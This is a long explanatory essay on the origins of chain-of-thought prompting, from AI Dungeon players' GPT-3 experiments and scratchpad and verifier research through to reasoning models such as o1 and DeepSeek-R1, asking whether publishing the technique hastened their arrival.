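# Chain-of-thought prompting and the path to reasoning models: did publication speed it up?

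## What chain-of-thought prompting and reasoning models are

Chain-of-thought prompting is a way of getting a large language model to write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before its final answer, using only the wording of the input. A reasoning model is a language model trained with reinforcement learning to write a long chain of thought before it answers, whether or not the user asks for one. Google researchers named the prompting technique in a January 2022 paper. OpenAI announced its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024, and the software developer Simon Willison, in *Notes on OpenAI's new o1 chain-of-thought models*, suggested thinking of it as a specialised extension of the prompting technique. If that is right, publishing the technique may have led to reasoning models sooner. But the technique may also have been so easy to find that publishing it made little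 difference.

### How a language model produces an answer

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It computes a probability for every token that might come next in a text. The software around the model picks a token, adds it to the end of the text and runs the model again on the longer text, repeating until the answer is complete. In each round, the model's only input is the text so far, including the tokens it has just produced.

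The probabilities depend on the model's weights, the many adjustable numbers inside it. Developers first set these by pre-training, in which the model learns from an enormous body of text. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). The result is a base model, which produces likely continuations of text and has had no further training for any task.

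Prompting changes only the model's input, not its weights. A few-shot prompt contains a few worked examples of the task before the real question, and a zero-shot prompt contains none. Fine-tuning changes the weights by training the model further on examples of the desired output, which somebody has to write or collect. Reinforcement learning also changes the weights, but it can work without example answers. The model produces attempts, a person or a program scores them, and training makes attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. In mathematics, the score can depend only on whether the final number is right.

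Prompting is the easiest of these methods to try, since anyone with access to a model can test a new prompt in a minute. Fine-tuning takes data and computing power. Reinforcement learning on a large model takes much more computing power and also needs a scoring rule that the model cannot easily exploit.

*Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, the Google paper by Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022), gives the standard illustration of the prompting technique. The prompt contains a solved problem followed by a new one for the model to solve. The solved problem asks how many tennis balls Roger has if he starts with 5 and buys 2 cans of 3. The new one asks how many apples a cafeteria has if it starts with 23, uses 20 for lunch and buys 6 more. In ordinary few-shot prompting, the solved problem gives only the answer, 11, and the model gives only an answer to the new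 one, 27, which is wrong. In chain-of-thought prompting, the solved problem includes the working: Roger started with 5 balls, 2 cans of 3 make 6, and 5 + 6 = 11. The model then writes out its own working, 23 − 20 = 3 and 3 + 6 = 9, and gets the right answer. The model's weights and the apple question are the same in both cases, and the prompts differ only by a couple of short sentences in the solved problem.

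A reasoning model needs no such example. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how the Chinese company DeepSeek built one. DeepSeek trained an experimental version, R1-Zero, by applying reinforcement learning directly to a base model, with no human-written reasoning to imitate. According to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), the reward came from fixed rules that checked whether the answer matched or the code ran, and whether the output followed the required format. R1-Zero reasoned well, but its chains of thought were hard to read and mixed languages. For the finished R1, DeepSeek therefore trained the model on thousands of readable examples before reinforcement learning.

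### Why written steps help

Chain-of-thought prompting helps partly because a model can do only a limited amount of computation for each token. Nearly all current language models are transformers, a type of neural network that passes its input through a fixed stack of layers. The number of layers is the same for the last token of a hard calculation as for the word "the". If a problem needs more sequential operations than the layers can carry out, a model that must answer at once cannot do the rest. If the model writes down an intermediate result, that result becomes part of the text, and the next pass through the layers can start from it. The pseudonymous essayist Gwern, in *NN Inner Monologue*, describes the model as reusing its own output as a working memory.

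In *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2023) proved theorems that formalize this intuition. Earlier work had shown that a transformer that answers immediately can solve only problems in a small class called TC⁰, roughly those that a circuit of fixed depth can solve however long the input grows. If standard conjectures in complexity theory hold, such a transformer can't do some simple-sounding tasks, such as telling whether a route exists between two points in a network, or simulating a finite-state machine, a device that reads symbols one by one and moves among a fixed set of states.

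How much a chain of thought adds to a transformer's abilities depends on its length relative to the input. If the number of steps grows only as the logarithm of the input length, the gain is slight, and Merrill and Sabharwal found no concrete reasoning problem where it would help. If the steps grow in proportion to the input, a transformer can simulate any finite-state machine. If they can grow as any fixed power of the input length, transformers can solve exactly the problems that an ordinary computer solves in polynomial time, the conventional definition of a tractable problem. These results rest on a close relationship between written steps and computing time. A transformer can simulate *t* steps of a Turing machine, the textbook model of a computer, with *t* steps of chain of thought. Conversely, a Turing machine needs at most about *t*² + *n*² steps to compute anything a transformer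 can compute with *t* written steps on an input of length *n*.

The theorems concern what a slightly idealised transformer could compute with some setting of its weights, not whether training ever finds that setting. Later theory is broadly consistent with them. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026), an overview, still places essentially all known results for transformers without a chain of thought inside TC⁰, and notes that with no limit on the number of steps a transformer can simulate any Turing machine. *Encoder-Decoder Transformers* (2026) credits Li and colleagues with the related finding that a chain of thought lets a model with a constant number of layers solve inherently serial problems that would otherwise need ever more layers.

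Extra tokens don't help if they carry no information, though. Wei and colleagues had their models print one dot for each character in the needed equation before answering, and the models did about as well as with no steps. That fits the working-memory account, since a dot stores no intermediate result. Steps written after the answer did not help either. A riddle in the safety report by Bengio and colleagues suggests why. It describes something that is dark, lives up high until it is ground, and sits dry until it is drowned. The model without reasoning answers "sugar cube" and then justifies that answer line by line. The reasoning model lists a pencil, coffee beans and a candle, compares them with the clues and chooses coffee beans. Both models write plenty of explanation, but only the reasoning model writes it before answering, when it can still affect the answer.

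The other standard reason is reliability. If any slip ruins the rest of a calculation, the chance of a correct result is the chance of getting each step right, raised to the power of the number of steps. Five steps at 90% each give 0.9⁵, or 59%, while five at 99% give 95%. Breaking a task into smaller, easier steps makes each one more reliable, and the small improvements compound. Gwern, whose toy model this is, guesses that getting the same improvement from a larger language model with ordinary prompts might take more than a tenfold increase in scale. The toy model treats errors as independent and final, whereas a longer chain of thought also leaves room to discard a bad candidate, as in the pencil example. It still helps explain why Wei and colleagues saw gains only in models with around 100 billion weights or more. Smaller models wrote fluent but illogical steps, and chaining unreliable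 steps gives worse results than guessing the answer directly.

Base models do not write out steps unasked, even though doing so helps them this much. Gwern speculates that this is because people rarely show their working in the text that models learn from, so a model imitating that text goes straight to an answer. On this view, the model already had the ability and needed only a prompt to use it.

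### How much rests on written reasoning today

In *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026), Ward, Gould, Woodruff and 18 co-authors measured what models can do without a chain of thought ("CoT"). They tested 14 models, from GPT-2 (2019) to OpenAI's GPT-5.5, on 43 sets of questions in mathematics, coding, general knowledge and other areas, using prompts and restrictions on the output format to prevent reasoning before the answer. They reported each model's 50% time horizon, which is how long a person takes to do tasks that the model gets right half the time. Without written reasoning, GPT-5.5's time horizon was about three minutes. The time horizon without CoT had doubled roughly every 373 days since 2019, though the 95% confidence interval runs from 167 to 691 days.

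With written reasoning, the comparable time horizons are hours long. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models and introduced the measure, gives GPT-5 a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes on its page *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. As of its May 2026 update, the page had no figure for the newer GPT-5.5. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026), METR's Ajeya Cotra reported a horizon of about 12 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, with an interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR's Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues added in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (November 2026) that the capabilities that matter for AI research were also getting harder to measure.

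Dividing Cotra's 12 hours by three minutes would give a factor of 240, but the underlying data don't support that precision. METR's tasks are mostly software work, and its agents use tools and act over many turns, so part of their advantage comes from running code and reading the output. The human times are uncertain in both estimates, and Ward and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.7 estimate many of theirs. They also call their three-minute figure a lower bound, because a ban on reasoning is unnatural for a model trained to reason. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's data and found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes hardly differ in difficulty for AI, so going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

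Still, the low end of Cotra's interval is about a hundred times the three-minute figure, and these cautions are unlikely to explain so large a gap. The trends have also diverged. An earlier METR paper found that horizons doubled every 182 days with reasoning, about twice as fast as without it. Ward and colleagues date the divergence to after GPT-4 (2023) and attribute it to models reasoning in writing, which they think has produced most of the capability gains since. If they are right, anything that shifted the arrival of reasoning models by even a few months also shifted the arrival of a large part of AI's current capabilities.

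### From 2017 to January 2025

The idea of having a model show its working is older than the 2022 paper. Wei and colleagues cite Ling and colleagues, who trained a model from scratch in 2017 to write out its reasoning on word problems, and Cobbe and colleagues, who fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3 to do the same in 2021. Merrill and Sabharwal treat the "scratchpad" that Nye and colleagues introduced in 2021 as the same kind of technique. Gwern traces the prompting version to July 2020, when early users of GPT-3, some of them playing the text adventure game AI Dungeon, found that a fictional dialogue could guide the model through arithmetic it otherwise got wrong.

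| Date | Event | How the model came to write steps |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | Ling and colleagues publish a model that writes out its reasoning on word problems | Training from scratch |
| July 2020 | GPT-3 and AI Dungeon users get step-by-step arithmetic out of a fictional dialogue | Prompting |
| 2021 | Nye and colleagues publish the scratchpad | Training or prompting |
| 2021 | Cobbe and colleagues publish GSM8K, a test of grade-school word problems, and results from a fine-tuned GPT-3 | Fine-tuning, with a second model to judge the solutions |
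| January 2022 | Wei and colleagues publish chain-of-thought prompting | Few-shot prompting |
| May 2022 | *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners* appears, with the phrase "Let's think step by step" | Zero-shot prompting |
| 12 September 2024 | OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) announces o1 | Reinforcement learning |
| January 2025 | DeepSeek publishes R1 and its training method | Reinforcement learning |

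Several groups had models write out their steps within two years of GPT-3's release. The technique was public after the May 2022 paper, but OpenAI didn't announce o1 until 28 months later. DeepSeek published R1 only about four months after that. How quickly outsiders found the prompt may therefore be weak evidence of how hard it was to find the training method.

### What publication could have changed

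"Did publication speed it up?" can mean at least three things, and the answers need not agree.

One way to measure the effect of publication is the counterfactual delay, which is how much later reasoning models would have arrived if a given result had stayed private. It depends on how soon somebody else would have found the same result, and on whether the lack of it was slowing anyone down. Withholding a paper that others would have matched in three months delays reasoning models by at most three months, and doesn't delay them at all if the obstacle was a weak base model or a shortage of chips.

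The question can also be about who had the technology. Even if o1 would have appeared in September 2024 regardless of what anyone published, open papers might still have determined whether OpenAI's rivals needed four months or two years to follow, and whether a company outside the United States could follow at all. Someone worried about a race between developers, or about one company alone holding a powerful system, may care more about who could follow and how soon than about the date of the first model.

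Publication may also speed up progress by attracting money. If a striking public result persuades investors and executives to spend much more on language models, the extra money speeds up work that has nothing to do with the original paper. Reasoning models are a further reason to buy chips, because they make it worthwhile to use more computation on each answer, known as test-time compute. Bengio and colleagues report that developers have announced data-centre investments of hundreds of billions of dollars. The effect on investment is the hardest to trace to the chain-of-thought paper, because the same years brought ChatGPT, larger models and many other reasons to invest.

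## Hobbyists who got GPT-3 to reason in steps, 2020 and 2021

In the text adventure game AI Dungeon, the player types what a character says or does and a language model continues the story. By July 2020, paying players could switch to a setting called Dragon, which ran on OpenAI's GPT-3. At the time, outsiders had to apply to OpenAI for access to GPT-3, so a game subscription of about $5 a month was the easiest way for most people to try it.

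Some players tried it on arithmetic. OpenAI had already reported that GPT-3 got most multiplication problems wrong. Gwern wrote that nobody had predicted before the model's release that having a fictional character work through the problems step by step would help.

### The evidence from July 2020

Alex Reisner told the story to a wide audience in The Atlantic in April 2026, in *How 4chan Gamers Accidentally Invented AI "Reasoning"*. Reisner credits players on 4chan, an anonymous message board, and argues that the AI industry has merely copied their trick. According to Lara Translate's *The Strange Origin of AI's 'Reasoning' Abilities*, a summary of the article, the players asked a game character to solve a maths problem and explain it step by step, and the model solved it in character. One player thought this made sense, since a model based on human language should have to be spoken to like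 a person.

Gwern, who was writing about GPT-3 at the time, credits a slightly wider group that includes early users of OpenAI's own interface to the model. Gwern's *'inner monologue (AI)' directory* lists what survives from that summer. It includes a 4chan screenshot in which players talk to Holo, a wolf spirit from a Japanese fantasy series, and another in which Lilly, from the visual novel *Katawa Shoujo*, does arithmetic. In one of two tweets dated 17 July 2020, a user called kleptid reported that GPT-3 could also learn to check possible answers one after another, like a loop in a computer program. Another user, blixt, found it helpful to have GPT-3 add an "internal monologue" in parentheses.

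A Twitter user who credited an AI Dungeon example also tried the idea on parity, which means telling whether a string of digits contains an odd or even number of 1s. Telling GPT-3 what parity meant was not enough. When the user also explained how to work it out by counting the 1s, GPT-3 worked through the steps fairly well.

These posts are good evidence that people were getting GPT-3 to work in steps, and showing others, within two months of OpenAI's paper on the model. We can't tell from them how often it worked, because players could regenerate any reply they didn't like and tended to post their successes. Some people who shared the wolf-girl example at the time warned that its anonymous poster might have faked it. Another player offered a character named Bob $1,000 to learn to balance parentheses, and mostly got narration that Bob had written the answer on the blackboard and was correct.

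The players do seem to have been among the first to get step-by-step working out of a large model by prompting alone, but Reisner's claim that the industry copied them is much less certain. Wei and colleagues presented their work as following from that of Ling and of Cobbe, and no surviving post shows that the idea passed from 4chan to Google.

### Robertson's recursive sum

The fullest worked example from 2020 is Zachary Robertson's *You Can Probably Amplify GPT3 Directly*, a post on LessWrong, a discussion forum with a strong interest in AI safety. Robertson wanted GPT-3 to add up a list of numbers by recursion, which means reducing a problem to a smaller version of itself. GPT-3 would remove the first number, add it to a running total, and repeat this with the remaining numbers.

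Robertson began by asking GPT-3 how to do this. The first plan was useless because it started by taking an item from an empty list. After Robertson questioned it, GPT-3 produced a workable plan, which started the total at zero and added one item at a time. Robertson then split the work between two GPT-3 sessions. One removed the first number from the list, and the other added that number to the total. For the list 9, 3, 4, 5, this gave the correct running totals of 9, 12, 16 and 21.

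Robertson had to ask again twice during this run because GPT-3 had given no usable answer. The run had eight steps, four removals and four additions, so about eight attempts in ten succeeded. If that rate were typical, a run with nobody to retry failed steps would complete all eight about 17% of the time (0.8⁸). Ten attempts are far too few for a reliable estimate, but the figure gives an idea of how much Robertson was contributing.

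GPT-3 did worse with larger numbers. It gave 483 for 455 + 38 because it failed to carry the 1. After Robertson explained the mistake, it got 278 + 56 and 245 + 76 right. But for 115 + 23, it wrote that it had to carry the 1 and arrived at 1,241. Robertson thought it had almost learned to carry and then overdone it.

This is closely related to chain-of-thought prompting, but Robertson carried the intermediate results by hand from one session to the other instead of leaving them in a single text for the model to build on. A program could have done this, and Robertson presented the post as a slow proof of concept for combining many GPT-3 sessions.

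Robertson called the idea "un-original" but said the implementation was the first he knew of. The vocabulary suggests that the idea came from AI safety research, where "amplifying" a model and "factoring" a question were already terms for proposals to have many copies of a limited system divide up a question too hard for any one of them. People in that field had been thinking about splitting problems into steps before GPT-3 existed.

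Robertson was also reasonably confident that anyone patient could reproduce the results in an hour, but at least two commenters could not. One, with Dragon switched on, pasted in the opening question and got back a suggestion to call a function named recursive_sum. This commenter had also failed to reproduce other celebrated GPT-3 examples, and found that the replies grew more confused as a session went on. A second commenter had similar trouble and suspected that AI Dungeon ran a weaker version of GPT-3 than OpenAI's own interface. Robertson answered that the first commenter had probably given up too soon, because users could reply to GPT-3 and teach it.

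A more mundane explanation may be that the first commenter tested the method on the wrong model. They had started the game in "custom" mode, and in a separate LessWrong discussion, *How far away is this from being implementable?*, the user oceaninthemiddleofanisland worked out that choosing "custom" gave players the weaker Griffin model. Starting from one of the standard scenarios and editing its text avoided the problem. If this was the cause, the commenter had no way of knowing it.

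A result that takes an hour to reproduce may take longer to find. In a comment under the post, apparently by Robertson, the writer concedes that finding the right prompts "was not trivial" and that they nearly quit several times. Once somebody had written the prompts down, little work remained, though other people still had trouble with it.

Robertson had made the technique work, but gave it little attention in a September 2020 talk on GPT-3. The slides, *GPT3: Imitation Learning that Imitates Learning*, cover it in a single line about breaking questions up, between two other prompting tips. Most of the talk was about whether GPT-3 infers the goals of the people whose text it imitates. According to Lara Translate's summary, Robertson, now a doctoral student at Stanford, remembers little about the discovery.

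### From a trick to a method

Other people did try to say what the examples had in common. In the same discussion, oceaninthemiddleofanisland argued that GPT-3 struggles when a small error ruins the result or when early words depend on later ones, because it cannot go back to revise. The commenter suggested making it work as people do, with several drafts, an explicit plan and a second person to object.

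For a coding problem, the user had GPT-3 propose five strategies, choose the most plausible, attempt it, list the mistakes it might have made and try again. For longer programs, the user had it simulate several people arguing about the requirements before writing any code. A single simulated speaker tends to stick to an early mistake, which a critic can point out. The user reported success with Boolean logic and simple equations, and described a long series of failed attempts to make GPT-3 rhyme, but gave no scores for any of it.

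Latitude, the company behind AI Dungeon, came closest to the later technique. In *How We Accidentally Gave our Bots Their Personalities* (2021), the company described a prompt in which each worked example has an input, a reason and an output. The new problem ends at the word "reason", so GPT-3 has to write a reason before its answer. This was few-shot chain-of-thought prompting, though not under that name, about a year before Google's paper.

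OpenAI had found that GPT-3 did no better than chance at telling whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, such as "carry" in "carry your camping gear" and "sound carries well over water". In the summer of 2020, a Latitude researcher found that adding an intermediate step that restated the inputs raised the results above chance. Gwern's directory lists an entry by Brockman from that year, apparently about the same work, with a score of 69% in its title, compared with about 50% for guessing. The score comes from the development set, the questions people use while adjusting a method, so it probably overstates somewhat how well the prompt works.

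Latitude's explanation was close to the working-memory account. It said that writing down information GPT-3 already has makes that information available for the answer. The company also noticed that the largest version of GPT-3 could manage more steps than a smaller one, though it wasn't sure how many. It then used the technique to run SantaBot, which awarded players points for Christmas cheer.

Laria Reynolds and Kyle McDonell described the practice in a February 2021 research paper, *Prompt Programming for Large Language Models*. They mainly argued that examples in a prompt often don't teach a model anything new. The examples help it locate a task it learned in training, and a well-worded instruction with no examples can sometimes do that better. They supported this with measurements on translation.

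In a shorter part of the paper, on reasoning, Reynolds and McDonell argued that the prompt should delay the answer to a hard problem because a model can do only so much computation per token. One of their examples defines f(x) as x times x and asks for f(f(3)), which is 81. They followed the question with the sentence "Let's solve this problem by splitting it into steps."

That sentence needs no worked examples, and it preceded the more famous "Let's think step by step" by 15 months. The authors also put a version of this material on a public website. They explained how to write step-splitting prompts and why these ought to work, but they offered the prompts as illustrations and did not measure how much they improved accuracy on a standard set of problems.

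Gwern also reports that EleutherAI "rediscovered" the technique before several academic groups did. EleutherAI was an online collective that formed in July 2020 to build a public replica of GPT-3, and most of its early members came from outside academic AI research. The report is weak evidence that another group found the technique independently, because Gwern gives no date, name or example and puts "rediscovered" in quotation marks. EleutherAI's members also belonged to the same small community as the GPT-3 enthusiasts, so some of them could easily have read about the technique first.

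### Did people keep it quiet?

The AI safety company Conjecture has claimed that the people who knew about the technique deliberately kept it to themselves. That could explain why it became famous only in 2022 if it was already known in 2020. In *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* (2023), which argues against speeding up AI progress, the company wrote that the technique took a few years to become known beyond a small circle around AI Dungeon. A commenter on the LessWrong version of the post asked why Conjecture believed AI Dungeon was the source. Someone replied on the company's behalf that a variety of sources had told it so, and had also told it that the idea "was kept from spreading for a significant amount of time". The reply named none of these sources, but linked to comments by Gwern on Reddit as a good account of the story.

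Some people may well have kept quiet about what they had found. The shortage of documents is roughly what one would expect if a few enthusiasts had agreed to say nothing. Conjecture also had no obvious reason to invent the detail, although the story suited its argument.

It is much harder to believe that any such restraint worked. The technique appeared on 4chan and Twitter in July 2020 and on LessWrong the same year. Latitude published a template for it in 2021, in a post that ends by inviting readers to apply for a job. Gwern, the one witness Conjecture names, writes elsewhere that GPT-3 enthusiasts discussed the discovery widely and that he highlighted it on his own page about the model. That page had readers, and he was also writing about GPT-3 on Twitter. On 17 July 2020 Gwern (2020) reminded GPT-3 users there that sampling can prove the presence of knowledge but not its absence, and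 some of his tweets about GPT-3 that month drew more than 13,000 views each. The delay was also shorter than "a few years", because Google's paper came 18 months after kleptid's tweets.

The commenter who challenged Conjecture said that working in steps is simply what people try when they want a model to do maths, and that AI labs had discussed it many times without any help from AI Dungeon. The commenter cited no documents for this either. If this is right, hobbyists could not have held the labs back by keeping quiet, because the labs already had the idea.

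The more likely explanation for the gap is that the technique was public but few influential people had a reason to believe in it. Anyone who came across it in 2020 would have seen an anonymous post in which a cartoon wolf did arithmetic, and might have failed to reproduce the result. This is some evidence that it mattered to publish a convincing measurement, which was still missing. Withholding a description of the technique would have achieved little, because descriptions were already public.

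### What the hobbyists lacked

Showing that a prompt helps requires running many questions through the same model with and without it, and counting the right answers without regenerating the bad ones. The AI Dungeon players instead adjusted each conversation as it went along and kept going until it worked. One commenter under Robertson's post recommended giving GPT-3 about four examples, then regenerating its next answers until they were good, and said it would do much better from then on. That may be sound advice for a player, but it makes it impossible to tell how much of the success came from the model.

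Another commenter warned that the examples most likely to spread would be the ones where it was hardest to see how much work the human was doing.

The hobbyists also had little control over what they were testing. Latitude chose the game's settings for storytelling and limited how much text the model could take in, which left little room for long working. It could also change the model behind Dragon, so even a careful experimenter could not be sure which model had produced a result. After a run of poor results, oceaninthemiddleofanisland began to suspect that Latitude had switched models without telling anyone, perhaps to save money, and later remembered once using the weaker model for a whole day without noticing.

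Brockman's 69% shows that an outsider with better access could produce a real score. But it was only one score, on a task about word meanings, where writing out steps helps less than in arithmetic. GSM8K, the benchmark known for the later gains, didn't exist until 2021.

The hobbyists were also limited by the size of the models they could use. The largest model available to the public was GPT-3, which had 175 billion weights, not far above the size at which Wei and colleagues later saw gains begin. Latitude could see that a smaller version of GPT-3 managed fewer steps, but nobody outside the large companies could check whether the technique worked better in models larger than GPT-3. Evidence that it did would have been the best reason to take the technique seriously, because it would have suggested that the effect was not peculiar to GPT-3 and would grow stronger in the next model.

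The players also could not train GPT-3, because OpenAI kept the weights to itself, which is why EleutherAI was trying to build a replica. A player who got a good chain of reasoning out of a character could save it, post it or paste it into the next prompt, but could not use it to train the model to reason that way by default.

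## Models trained on written steps before 2022

Unlike the hobbyists, researchers with their own models could train them on worked solutions, and some had been doing so since 2017. By the end of 2021, teams at OpenAI and Google had measured how much written steps help.

### Written rationales for algebra

In *Program Induction by Rationale Generation* (2017), Ling, Yogatama and colleagues at DeepMind, Google's AI subsidiary, trained a neural network to solve multiple-choice algebra problems like those in American graduate admission tests. A network trained only on questions and answers has to infer the chain of operations between them, and there are far too many possible chains to search. The researchers therefore trained theirs on rationales, which are explanations in words and formulas that reach the answer in small steps.

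The team gathered 34,202 problems with rationales from practice material for the tests. Paid online workers wrote another 70,318, each modelled on an existing problem but with a different answer and rationale. After setting aside 500 problems and removing near-copies of them, the team had about 101,000 left for training.

The network wrote a program in which each instruction either printed a word of the rationale or did a calculation. For a problem about drawing two kings from a pack of 52 cards, one instruction calculated the number of possible pairs, 1,326, and another printed it. The network chose the right option on 91 of 250 test questions, or 36.4%. Guessing would get about 20%, and the difference is too large to be explained by luck. But most of the problems it solved took one or two operations, such as finding how many cakes are needed for 120 slices if each cake is cut into 10.

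Ling and colleagues also trained ordinary text-generating networks on the same rationales, without the built-in calculations. These scored between 20.2% and 20.8%, so learning to write explanations had not helped them. The networks were small and had no pre-training, and the result fits the later finding by Wei and colleagues that written steps help only large models. The idea and a public dataset of 100,000 rationales were available in 2017, but no language model of the time could have made much use of them.

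### GSM8K and its verifier

In October 2021, Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues at OpenAI returned to the problem with a much stronger model. In *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, they fine-tuned versions of GPT-3 on worked solutions. They considered the 2017 dataset repetitive and its rationales badly checked, so they commissioned a new dataset, GSM8K. Freelancers wrote the first thousand problems, and the data-labelling company Surge AI helped with the rest. Other workers then solved the problems again to catch mistakes.

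GSM8K has about 8,500 problems, 7,500 for training and 1,000 for testing, and each takes two to eight steps of basic arithmetic. In one, Beth bakes four batches of two dozen cookies and shares them among 16 people. The steps in the written solution are that she has 8 dozen cookies, which is 96, so each person gets 6. Cobbe and colleagues asked for solutions in everyday language partly because they expected these to give insight into language models' "internal monologues". A GPT-3 user had tweeted almost the same phrase in July 2020, though the paper cites no hobbyists.

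Fine-tuning on these solutions worked poorly. Cobbe and colleagues extrapolated that a model would need about 10¹⁶ weights, some 57,000 times as many as GPT-3, to solve 80% of the test problems. GPT-3 itself would probably need at least a hundred times more training data to reach the same score.

Cobbe and colleagues also trained a version of GPT-3 with 6 billion weights to give answers without writing any steps first. It scored 5.2%, compared with 20.6% for the same model trained on full solutions. Some of this difference may come from an attached calculator, which filled in the results of sums as the model wrote them and would have been little use to a model that wrote none. Even so, the difference is large, and it's the clearest measurement of the value of written steps published by then. The researchers gave this result one sentence, in a passage on how to prepare a model for the method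 they cared about more.

That method used a verifier, a second model that judges solutions. The researchers first fine-tuned a model to write solutions, stopping early because its solutions became too similar with more training. They had it write 100 solutions to every training problem, around 750,000 in all, and marked each one right or wrong by its final answer alone. They then trained the verifier on the marked solutions to estimate the chance that a solution is correct. To answer a new problem, the system writes 100 solutions, the verifier scores them, and the system returns the highest-scoring one.

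In one test problem, a kennel has three German shepherds that each eat 5 kilograms of food a day and two bulldogs that each eat 3, and the task is to work out how much food it needs for a week. The full-size fine-tuned GPT-3 answered 56, the total for one dog of each kind. The 6-billion-weight model with a verifier gave the right answer, 147. Over the whole test, the small model with a verifier slightly outperformed the fine-tuned GPT-3, which was about 30 times larger.

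According to OpenAI's summary, its best system solved 55% of a set of GSM8K problems, nearly twice the accuracy of fine-tuned GPT-3 without a verifier. A small sample of children aged 9 to 12 scored 60% on the same problems.

So three months before Google's paper, OpenAI knew that a model does far better if it writes out its working before it answers, and that extra computation when answering could replace a large increase in model size. In a section headed "Test Time Compute", Cobbe and colleagues varied the number of solutions the verifier could choose from. Accuracy rose up to about 400 solutions and then fell, probably because a larger pool was more likely to contain a wrong solution that the verifier scored highly.

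"Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems" found that labeling final answers right or wrong was enough to train a useful verifier, although this meant that a solution with bad reasoning and a lucky answer counted as correct. OpenAI later tried judging every step instead. The paper compared the verifier's running estimate to a value function, which in reinforcement learning predicts how well an attempt will turn out. But it used the verifier only to choose among finished solutions, and did not train the solution-writing model with the verifier's scores.

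OpenAI also did not report any results from simply putting a few of the worked solutions into GPT-3's prompt. The experiment would have been easy, since the company had the model, the problems and the solutions. Its staff may have tried it privately, but if they didn't, even a team with everything it needed could overlook the prompting technique.

Other researchers were also working on verifiers when OpenAI was. Cobbe and colleagues cite a paper from the previous month in which Shen and colleagues trained a single model to both write and rank solutions to word problems. Those solutions were mathematical expressions rather than sentences. Withholding OpenAI's verifier would probably have delayed others very little. The dataset may have mattered more because it gave everyone the same clean test for showing improvement, though any well-funded laboratory could have paid for a similar one.

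The forecast of 10¹⁶ weights soon looked far too pessimistic. In December 2023, *TinyGSM* described a model with 1.3 billion weights that scored 68.2% on GSM8K by itself and 81.5% with a verifier. Its developers had trained it on new problems and Python solutions generated by GPT-3.5, a successor to GPT-3. This result is consistent with Cobbe and colleagues' other estimate, that much more data would be needed, but language models had made such data easy to produce.

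### Scratchpads

In November 2021, Nye, Andreassen and colleagues, a group working mostly at Google, published *Show Your Work*. They observed that language models could write short computer programs but could not predict the programs' output. They attributed this failure to the limit on computation per token, and proposed letting the model write any text in a "scratchpad" before answering.

Their simplest test was addition. To teach a model to add 29 and 57, they trained it to write these lines before the answer:

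```
2 9 + 5 7 , C: 0
2 + 5 , 6 C: 1
, 8 6 C: 0
0 8 6
```

The digit after "C" is the carry. The model adds 9 and 7, writes down 6 and carries 1. It then adds 2, 5 and the carried 1 to get 8, with nothing to carry. The last line puts the final carry in front of the digits, and the model gives 86 as its answer. A year earlier, Robertson had struggled to explain carrying to GPT-3 in conversation, but this format gives the carried digit its own place on every line.

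Nye and colleagues fine-tuned models of 2 million to 1 billion weights on 100,000 sums with numbers of up to eight digits. Above a certain size, models with a scratchpad could do the sums, while those without one failed at every size. On longer numbers, of nine and ten digits, models without a scratchpad failed completely, and models with one did better the larger they were.

Every training example for the scratchpad models spelled out the method, and this extra information might have been the real reason they did better. To check, the researchers took models trained with a scratchpad and trained them further to answer directly. These did no better than models trained without a scratchpad, so the benefit came from writing the steps while answering.

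The second task was to evaluate polynomials, such as −7*x*² + 7*x* + 5 at *x* = 1. In the scratchpad, the model works out each term separately, here −7, 7 and 5, and then adds them to get 5.

The third was to run Python programs. The model writes a trace, which lists each line in the order the computer would execute it, followed by the values of all the variables at that point. One program doubles the number 8 twice in a loop, so its trace shows the number going from 8 to 16 to 32 and a counter going from 2 to 0. The researchers used invented programs like this one and then harder ones written by people.

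| Task | How the model learned the task | Correct without scratchpad | Correct with scratchpad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polynomials | 4 examples in the prompt | 8.8% | 20.1% |
| Polynomials | Fine-tuning | 31.8% | 50.7% |
| Invented programs | 3 examples in the prompt | 11% | 26.5% |
| Invented programs | Fine-tuning | 20% | 41.5% |
| Human-written programs | Fine-tuning on 374 programming tasks | 10.3% | 5.1% |
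| Human-written programs | The same, plus 17,000 programs written by the model | 5.1% | 17.3% |
| Human-written programs | The same, plus two large outside datasets | Not reported | 26.6% |

When the model had only 374 tasks to learn from, the scratchpad made it worse at human-written programs. The researchers got more data by having a model with 137 billion weights write programs for the same tasks. Running these in Python gave a correct trace of each program, even if the program did not do what the task asked. With the added data, the scratchpad model's score more than tripled, while the score of the model that answered directly fell by half. People did not have to write these added examples, as they had for OpenAI's solutions.

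The two rows with examples in the prompt show few-shot chain-of-thought prompting, tested against ordinary prompting on the same model two months before Google's better-known paper. The score on invented programs depends on a change to the scoring rule. The model kept giving its final value the wrong variable name, and the researchers decided to accept that name. Under their original rule, the score would have been roughly zero. The polynomial result doesn't depend on this change.

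Google researchers had already published the prompting effect for polynomials and small programs, and OpenAI had published a set of word problems with plain-English solutions. Combining the two gives an experiment very close to the one Wei and colleagues reported in January 2022. Maarten Bosma was an author of both Google papers, so at least one person could have carried the idea directly from one team to the other. In *Teach Language Models to Reason*, Zhou (2023), another author of the January paper, told an audience that chain of thought "stands on giants" and named the work of Ling, Cobbe and Nye.

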